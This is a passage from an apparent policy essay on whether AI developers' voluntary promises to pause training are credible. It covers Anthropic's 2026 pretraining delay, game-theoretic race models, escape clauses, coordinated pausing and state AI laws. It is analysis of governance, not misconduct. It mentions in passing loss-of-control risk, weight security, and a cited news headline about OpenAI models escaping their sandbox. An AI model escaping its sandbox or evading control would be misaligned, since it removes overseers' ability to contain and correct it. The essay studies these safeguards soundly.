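OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. This is worrying for conditional pauses, because whether a company may continue training depends on how secure its weights are.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that had excellent security but never discussed it would get zero, while one that was good at publishing documents would do well. Wang and her colleagues thought companies should have to show how they meet their commitments, since otherwise nobody can hold them to account. A low score is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check whether a company kept its promise, but weak evidence that the company broke it.

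The Seoul commitments of 2024 provide a cruder test. One of them was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, which is much easier than pausing development. Ten months after that deadline, at least four of the sixteen original signatories had still produced nothing that METR counted as a framework.

Broader safety ratings are no more encouraging. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, independent experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. The index is weaker evidence than the White House study of whether companies keep their promises, because it grades overall safety and the institute campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI.

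All these promises were easier to keep than a promise to pause would be. If companies only half keep promises that require some staff time and a little less secrecy, they probably won't do better when keeping a promise means giving up a product launch. But a pause is much more visible than a gap in a disclosure, and a company may take more care over its promises if newspapers will notice when it breaks one.

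### A delay without a rule

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic may extend it in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Customers can still use the models they already have.

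Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay is meant to make the model's weights harder to steal and to align the model better. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard.

In recent months Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The earlier transfers have no end date, so they could slow the development of new models for longer than the six weeks.

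The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps to build its successor. How much it slows the loop depends on how long each generation takes. If a generation took 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 16 percent, to 104 days. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, and a 90-day wait would double the length of the same cycle.

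The delay differs from the pause that Anthropic promised in 2023 in almost every respect except who decides:

| | Pause promised in 2023 | Delay announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A test shows that a model is near a threshold and its safeguards aren't ready | The leaders' judgement, with no test or incident cited |
| What stops | Training, and release where the model needs safeguards it lacks | The pretraining of one model |
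| What ends it | The required security is in place | The leaders are satisfied with progress, in January at the earliest |
| What outsiders can compare it with | A published list of security measures | No published standard |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Does the delay make the promise unnecessary?

The episode refutes one simple argument for promises, which is that no company at the frontier will slow down unless it has promised to beforehand. Anthropic had no obligation to wait, since its policy had said only, since April, that it was free to pause and would "strongly consider" doing so. The delay also came before training, whereas a threshold rule might not have required a halt until a test during training gave warning.

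But a promise to pause is meant for occasions when the company's leaders don't want to stop, and this time they did. The delay shows that Anthropic will wait at least six weeks when its leaders think it wise, but not whether it would wait if a rule required it and they thought it unwise.

The old policy could also have required a much longer pause than the six weeks Anthropic has committed to so far. If a model crossed the automated-research threshold in January 2027 and the company met its July target for security, the pause would have lasted about six months.

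Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time in AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He says American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress now would have taken about twelve weeks then.

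The company could still have lost less from the delay than it appears. Researchers can use the time to prepare a better training run, and the company can use the spare computing power for customers or smaller experiments. Large projects also slip for ordinary reasons. Amodei announced the delay on the last day of the month in which training was due to start, and outsiders don't know whether everything else was ready. If the run would have slipped by four weeks anyway, the company gave up only two of the six weeks it took credit for.

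Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's. They may be able to check whether the computers and data were ready in November and what the company did with the extra time. Without a report from them, the staff transfers are probably the more convincing part of the announcement, because moving more than 100 people off the company's main product has to be deliberate.

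### How outsiders reacted

Anthropic made the announcement while many people who worry about AI risk were turning against it. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Answering this criticism would have been a reason to delay the model and to announce the delay publicly.

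Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was not persuaded by Amodei's wider argument. Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, but Mowshowitz thinks even the best practice Anthropic is aiming for is "woefully inadequate".

In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was importantly costly. He never defined "extended", so a six-week pause might or might not qualify. Mowshowitz had criticized vague thresholds and had no product to sell, so his example shows how easily people write them even without a commercial motive.

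### Why the share price says little

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9 percent higher, at $106.45. That rise alone doesn't show that investors reward caution or that a pause costs a company nothing. If both were true, supporters of conditional pauses could answer the claim that competition makes such pauses impossible.

One day's price is too little evidence for that conclusion. It was only the shares' seventh day of trading, and they had been swinging wildly. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) describes the fall on the second day. *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) notes that they were by then back near the offer price of $83. On Friday 27 November, the last trading day before the announcement, they rose 10.98 percent, according to *Anthropic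 Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (EconoTimes, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent on the Monday that Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent. If the shares would have matched the index without any news about Anthropic, about 14.4 points are left to explain. If their daily movements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is only a guess from so few days, they would move at least 14.4 points up or down on about one day in seven.

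There was other news as well. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report from soon after the opening, linked the rise to rumours that Anthropic's November revenue was better than expected. It also cited an analyst who expected annualised revenue to grow about 10 percent in November, from $81 billion at the end of October. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had also circulated over the weekend.

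The size of the rise also suggests that the delay wasn't its main cause. The Chinese report valued the company at $1.32 trillion when its shares stood at about $100, so the day's gain of $14.57 a share added roughly $190 billion. Investors might well pay that much for unexpectedly fast growth, but they would have to value caution extraordinarily highly to pay it for a six-week delay.

Even if the announcement did raise the price, investors may have liked something other than the safety work. Some may have concluded that a company willing to wait must be well ahead of its rivals. Others may have thought that the rules Amodei was proposing would protect the leading companies. The price might also have risen further without the delay.

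A good measure of the cost of pausing would draw on several delays at several companies, on dates that investors could not have predicted and with little other news that day. A six-week delay would also be a poor guide to a year-long pause, when customers might leave and rivals might overtake the company. In any case, share prices reflect what a pause is worth to shareholders, and Anthropic's 2023 promise was supposed to hold even if pausing lost them a lot of money.

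## What happens when rivals are not bound

A pause harms a company more if its rivals use the time to overtake it. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping the pause commitment in 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The strength of that argument depends on what each developer would do if it could count on the others to pause.

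### Two games

Suppose two developers have reached a threshold without the required safeguards, and each must decide whether to pause. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to the developer, and the second is its value to the rival. The figures are illustrative.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

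If the rival pauses, the developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the developer gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. Each therefore continues whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose both believe that continuing could cause a catastrophe that would hurt them equally, and that this risk costs each of them 2 on average if either one continues. Every outcome except a joint pause gets worse by 2:

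| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Developer continues | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the rival continues, the developer still does better by continuing. But if the rival pauses, the developer now gets 3 by pausing and only 2 by continuing. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other will. For any expected loss *h* greater than 1, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival's chance of pausing is above 1/*h*, which is one half for a loss of 2 and one fifth for a loss of 5. If a second developer's work would add more than 1 to the expected loss, pausing is best even when the rival continues.

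Two companies can agree about the market and still be playing different games, because one fears a catastrophe more than the other does. Researchers also disagree about which game describes the race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that under certain conditions universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, although everyone would be better off with joint restraint. It adds that people may treat falling behind as a certain, immediate disaster and a catastrophe as only a possibility, which would speed up the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing whether to race or pause, cites earlier work that calls the race a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, because racing makes great-power conflict and loss of control more likely for everyone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in such situations, treats capability races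 as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### What a promise changes

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause depended on its own tests and safeguards, and ordinary competition did not excuse breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that keeps such a promise gets 0, while its rival continues and gets 4. In the assurance game, the same promise can work because a rival that believes the promise does best by pausing too.

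A developer takes less risk by promising to pause only if its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that believes this promise gets 3 from a joint pause and 1 from a race, so it pauses. But the developer could then gain 1 by continuing, so the penalty for breaking the promise must be larger than 1. If both developers make the promise and each would lose 2 by breaking it, continuing against a paused rival yields 2 instead of 4, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

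In an assurance game, developers need no penalty to keep such a promise, but they may still have trouble believing each other. A developer that secretly plans to continue would make the same promise, because it gets 2 if its rival pauses and −1 if its rival continues. The rival therefore needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as an inspector's report that the training computers are idle.

### Racing for a single prize

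*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses an early mathematical model of an AI race to show how competition affects safety when teams make no promises. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

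Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's ability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

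*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning that ability varies twice as much as the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
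| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does. More surprisingly, information about rivals can too, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know its rivals' progress has less reason to do so. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

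The warning about information comes from a model in which teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to one another, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they can give up. The warning therefore may not count against safety frameworks, which have companies test their AI models and publish what they find.

### Pledges with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added promises and punishments to a model of an AI race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two teams work towards a large prize over many rounds. Safe development costs money and advances a team by one step per round, while unsafe development costs nothing and advances it by *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. A team that wins by taking risks may suffer a setback that wipes out all its gains.

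Two unsafe teams reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones. If *s* is 1.5, both teams do better by being unsafe when the chance of a setback is below about 33 percent, because the extra speed outweighs the risk. Above about 78 percent, teams adopt safe development without intervention. Only the range between those figures needs a remedy, because both teams would do better if both were safe, but teams that copy whoever is most successful drift into unsafe development.

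Before the race, each team may offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. If a team commits and then cheats, either the other team or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. The other team loses some speed itself if it imposes the penalty. A team that openly refuses to commit faces no penalty.

In a population of 100 teams that copy successful ones, teams that openly refuse to sign the pledge dominate when the risk is low. In part of the middle range of risk, the most common teams are those that sign, develop safely with other signatories and punish cheats. Punishing every unsafe team, whether or not it signed, does worse because it can suppress useful risk-taking when the danger is low. The pledges also need effective punishment, since some teams that sign and cheat survive when punishing them hurts the punisher a lot relative to the harm it does the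 cheat.

As in the model, companies are free to refuse the safety frameworks, but the frameworks lack the model's automatic penalty. The model therefore supports a stronger arrangement than the one companies have. It also takes a narrow view of the public good, since a setback ruins only the team that took the risk and hurts nobody outside the race. Counting the victims of an engineered pandemic would shrink the range of conditions in which unsafe development is best for everyone.

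### Rivals who can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can at any time change how fast they develop their technology. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm can race, pause, or pace, which means keeping level with safety knowledge.

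Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. The model compares these two amounts with the risk of disaster, averaged into a single rate. If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, there are three cases:

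- Below a rate of 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Racing earns both of them more, even allowing for the risk.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the assurance game.
- Above 1, firms no longer race whatever happens, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

Below 0.5, no deal to pause would benefit both firms, so a promise to pause would have to benefit somebody else. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the public might want them to stop at a much lower level of risk. A promise is most useful in the middle range, where each firm would pace if it expected the other to.

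Secrecy makes things worse in this model, because a firm that can hide its internal AI models for a while can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect of secrecy; the results differ because firms in this model can respond to a breach by racing. This model is the better guide to conditional promises, since a company can't make its pause depend on its rivals' behaviour unless it can see that behaviour.

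People in a laboratory game responded to their rivals much as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired more than 300 participants. In each round a player could advance one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and unsafe choices added to the player's own chance of a setback, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Behaviour was no different at 60 percent than at 90, and players' general taste for risk didn't predict their choices, so neither of the preregistered hypotheses was supported. But players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the result needs replicating, and company boards may not behave like volunteers in a game.

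### Escape clauses from 2023 to 2026

The people who wrote the first frameworks foresaw the problem of rivals. METR warned in 2023 that its policies could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. It therefore advised companies to include an escape clause, and OpenAI and Anthropic later wrote narrower ones of their own:

| Clause | When the company may relax its safeguards or keep scaling | What it must do |
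|---|---|---|
| METR's advice, 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and the company has tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation | Tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe, and work with governments on limits for everyone |
| Anthropic's version 2, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic would add little to the risk | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act |
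| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the danger, and stay more protective than the rival |

METR's clause has the harshest terms. The company must admit that a catastrophic risk already exists and that its own systems contribute to it. It must also answer for its decision to go ahead.

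Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic must delay only when rivals' conduct makes a delay reasonable, whereas the earlier policy required it to pause unless a rival's conduct excused it from doing so. An appendix describes three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor that has such a model or is about to have one can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic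 will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix leaves out the situation that worries most people, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. It also concedes that it often won't have the information to know which situation it is in.

### Whether such clauses empty the promise

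An escape clause can make a promise to pause easier to believe. Few outsiders would trust a company to stop for years while a careless rival took over its market, but they might trust it to stop while its rivals also held back. The clause weakens the promise least if using it carries a penalty, as it does for a government that dismisses its central banker.

METR's clause requires a company to tell the authorities that its own work is unsafe. A company that did so could expect resignations, lawsuits and perhaps an order to stop, so it would have little reason to use the clause as an excuse. OpenAI's clause also requires a public announcement, but the company can reassure people at the same time that it isn't adding much to the danger.

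Any clause based on a company's own contribution to the risk has a weakness, because each company can argue that its contribution is small. Suppose five developers each create an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The combined risk would be about 9.6 percent, and if one developer stopped, it would fall only to about 7.8 percent. Each could truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points to a danger that exists anyway. If all five relied on that argument, none would stop and the risk would remain at about 9.6 percent.

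When one company uses its clause to continue without full safeguards, it can become the careless rival that allows the next company to use its own. A single developer that never made a promise could start this sequence.

Anthropic promises less in its appendix, so there are fewer ways for it to go wrong like this. Its commitment to match careful competitors suits an assurance game, where a company mainly needs to know that the others will hold back too. But the standard of proof is high. If four competitors each had an 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, and those chances were independent, the chance that all four could would be only about 41 percent. And if every company adopted the same rule while none had strong safeguards, the rule wouldn't require any of them to delay, so such promises can sustain a joint pause but don't start one.

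Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead could start a pause, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's safeguards. But it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom be in that position. When it is, it gives up relatively little by delaying, because it can end the delay once the lead has gone.

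### One company pausing alone

Karnofsky argued in 2026 that some rivals would treat a pause by a single company as an opportunity. They could use the time to win the paused company's customers and recruit its frustrated researchers. Afterwards, the world's most capable models might belong to developers that cared less about safety. This is a strong argument if rivals are playing a prisoner's dilemma, because a pause does not change what they want.

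The reply is that a pause could change what rivals believe. Giving up a year's revenue is stronger evidence of alarm than publishing an essay, because a company would be unlikely to accept that loss unless it was alarmed. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the next models will be catastrophically dangerous. It also thinks a leading company would be 50 percent likely to stop for a year if it had found real evidence of danger, and 5 percent likely if it hadn't. Seeing the company stop should raise the rival's estimate of the danger to about 53 percent. The rival would then expect a larger loss from continuing (*h* in the earlier tables), which could turn its prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

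The signal works only if the rival has no better explanation for the pause. The rival might think the paused company had botched a training run, run short of computing power, or was lobbying for rules that suited it. The company could make its reasons more convincing by letting outside researchers see the evidence, though it would then risk showing them how to build the dangerous model.

A leader that pauses alone also loses some of its lead. In the laboratory game, players who were behind took more risks, so a rival that was catching up might feel less pressure to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can slow down until its rival catches up. Then either both firms keep pace with safety, or the rival keeps racing and the leader has given up its advantage for nothing. In one worked case from the middle range of risk, a leader that tried slowing down against a rival that never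 stopped racing lost only about 1.5 percent of its expected value. That leader began with a small lead and resumed racing as soon as its rival caught up, so the figure applies better to a short trial pause than to one lasting years.

Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more is a trial of this kind. Lifland's modelling suggests that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research continues while the training run is on hold. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If he is roughly right, the delay gives rivals little advantage and little evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice. He expects Anthropic's 14-day waiting period to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress.

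Rival chief executives supported Amodei's September call to slow down, but this doesn't show whether they prefer a joint pause, since a company planning to race would also like the others to slow down. Delaying their own work to match another company's delay would be much better evidence.

### Pausing together

If nobody wants to stop first, developers could agree beforehand to stop together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme in which one company's failed test stops work at every participating company:

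1. Developers or outside auditors test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research papers.
3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, finds out why the model failed and builds safeguards.
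5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme addresses the fear of losing ground, since competitors stop at the same time. It also gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety work, because a rival's failed test would halt the company's own projects too.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run a coordinated pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor, or obey a legal requirement. They like the voluntary version least. A contract would be firmer, although a company could still break it and pay the penalty. They think a shared auditor is the most promising compromise between what would be best for society and what companies might accept. The auditor would test every company's models, notify the other companies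 when a model failed, and decide when work could resume. In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want the law to require pauses.

A contract among competitors could itself be illegal. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bars companies from making agreements that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts might not accept a good public purpose as a defence. From a customer's point of view, the leading suppliers of a product would be agreeing to hold back better versions of it.

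Alaga and Schuett suggested several ways around the antitrust problem. Each company could promise on its own to pause, without discussing it with the others. A company that found a dangerous ability could warn its rivals without mentioning any plan to pause, or let an auditor pass on the warning. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, could require its members to promise to pause. Governments could grant an exemption, as they have for other industries on matters of public importance. Alaga and Schuett are not antitrust specialists and recommended getting a formal legal opinion.

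These precautions keep companies from discussing their plans, which makes it harder for them to assure one another that they will stop. Alaga and Schuett also advised against retaliating against companies that stay out, which removes one way of pressuring them. The pledges studied by Han and colleagues would fit within that limit, since only teams that sign and then cheat would be punished under them. Anthropic's appendix is close to the idea of separate promises, because in it the company publicly states how it will respond to competitors without any agreement between them.

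Companies might also abuse a joint pause. A leader could trigger one dishonestly to protect its position, and a company that had fallen behind could trigger one to catch up. Open testing and whistleblower protections would make this harder. A shared auditor would also help, as long as no company could decide when a rival's model had failed a test.

### Agreement with China

Even if every American developer joined such a scheme, Chinese developers could carry on. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for China to catch up, export controls to limit its supply of advanced chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The first reason still applies to a pause of a few weeks. But Amodei now says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so China could catch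 up during a pause of several years.

Lifland thinks safety requires a slowdown of several years. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. Because the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he wants, he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

Amodei opposes a pause partly because of the same competition. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But he emphasizes rules for American companies much more. Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough to make the risk very small.

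An agreement between governments would avoid the antitrust problem but would be harder to enforce. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that no global authority could compel a state to comply, that a country could conduct training runs in secret, and that people may not recognise a dangerous ability until somebody has built it. The countries would also start from different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that a country in the lead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

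Lifland proposes that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down. Under this plan, as under METR's escape clause, developers pause first and resume if a rival refuses to stop. Under its current policy, Anthropic keeps developing and won't promise to delay until it has evidence about its rivals. In an assurance game, that difference could decide the outcome, because two sides that each wait for the other to stop will both keep going.

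## Whether voluntary frameworks bring stricter law or hold it off

A law could spare developers the choice between racing and pausing alone, because it would bind every company in a government's jurisdiction at once. The people who designed conditional pauses hoped that voluntary frameworks would prepare the way for such laws. Economists who study self-regulation have reason to expect the opposite, since companies may restrain themselves just enough to make a strict law seem not worth the trouble.

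### Two predictions

Christiano argued in 2023 that voluntary frameworks made effective regulation more likely. Published policies would show officials what companies could already do, which could help justify requiring it of every company. Companies would also develop procedures and experience that regulators would need, and their example would make costly precautions seem more legitimate. Christiano admitted that he was no expert on policy, but said he would have significant reservations about the frameworks if he thought they made regulation harder.

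METR described the frameworks as a testbed for later rules. It hoped that several developers would soon have policies they had tested, and that governments could then borrow the methods and hire people who had used them. METR also expected outsiders to want higher standards than the companies had set themselves. If METR was right, law should follow the frameworks and be stricter.

One reader replied to Christiano that companies would instead lobby governments to adopt the companies' own scheme, which would make people feel safe without protecting them.

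*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, presents an economic model in which companies regulate themselves to keep the public from pushing for a law. Companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to organise a campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it does, both sides lobby, and the government sets a rule.

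Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. The public would gain 6 by campaigning, so it has no reason to campaign if the companies voluntarily provide safety worth 6. The companies save the difference between 6 and 10, as well as the money they would have spent on lobbying, and they have no reason to offer more than 6. If an accident angers voters and lowers the cost of a campaign to 2, the companies must offer 8. If a campaign would cost more than 10, they don't need to offer anything.

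In this example, the public does no worse than if it had fought for a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off, once the cost of lobbying is included. They also found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

But the bargain works only if the companies keep providing the promised safety. If the public accepts a promise worth 6, the company may rewrite it a few years later so that it is worth only 3. The public would then have to mount a campaign after all.

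A voluntary code can also fail while it is still in force. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes, in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

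The study doesn't show whether the programme delayed legislation, but it suggests that a law could improve on a voluntary code by adding penalties, as long as the code's requirements are strict enough.

### What the new laws require

California added penalties to the companies' own frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

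New York and Illinois followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template. The EU went further in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025:

| Rules | In force | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments for each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | No express power |
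| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | No express power |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus an independent audit every year | No express power |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025, with enforcement of the law behind it from August 2026 | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed only if the model meets them | Yes, under the AI Act |

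None of the three state laws requires a halt. Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what should happen if the safeguards fall short, so a company could comply with a framework that never mentions pausing.

If a framework contains a promise to pause, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable while it remains in the framework, but the company can change it. The law requires the company to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic's own rule is stricter and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

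The EU Code comes closest to a legal conditional pause. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it get a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead, if necessary by withholding or withdrawing the model. Under the Act, the European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But each signatory proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so companies still set much of the standard they have to meet.

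California and New York both considered stronger rules. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). A year later he signed SB 53, which its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had softened after industry pushback.

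New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the final version doesn't contain the ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving a first violation at $1 million and later ones at $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

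Both states kept the duty to follow a framework but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York could still tighten its rules without a new statute, because the act lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write regulations. Illinois also made a substantive addition, an audit that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as a move from relying on companies' own documents to independent verification. But Latham & Watkins describes it as a compliance audit, so an auditor may well find that a company fully complied with a weak framework.

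### Holding companies to their own words

Requiring a company to follow its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. The company can be penalized for breaking a clear promise, but it has room to argue over whether it broke a vague one, and it can't break one it never made. Two complaints against OpenAI in 2026 illustrate this.

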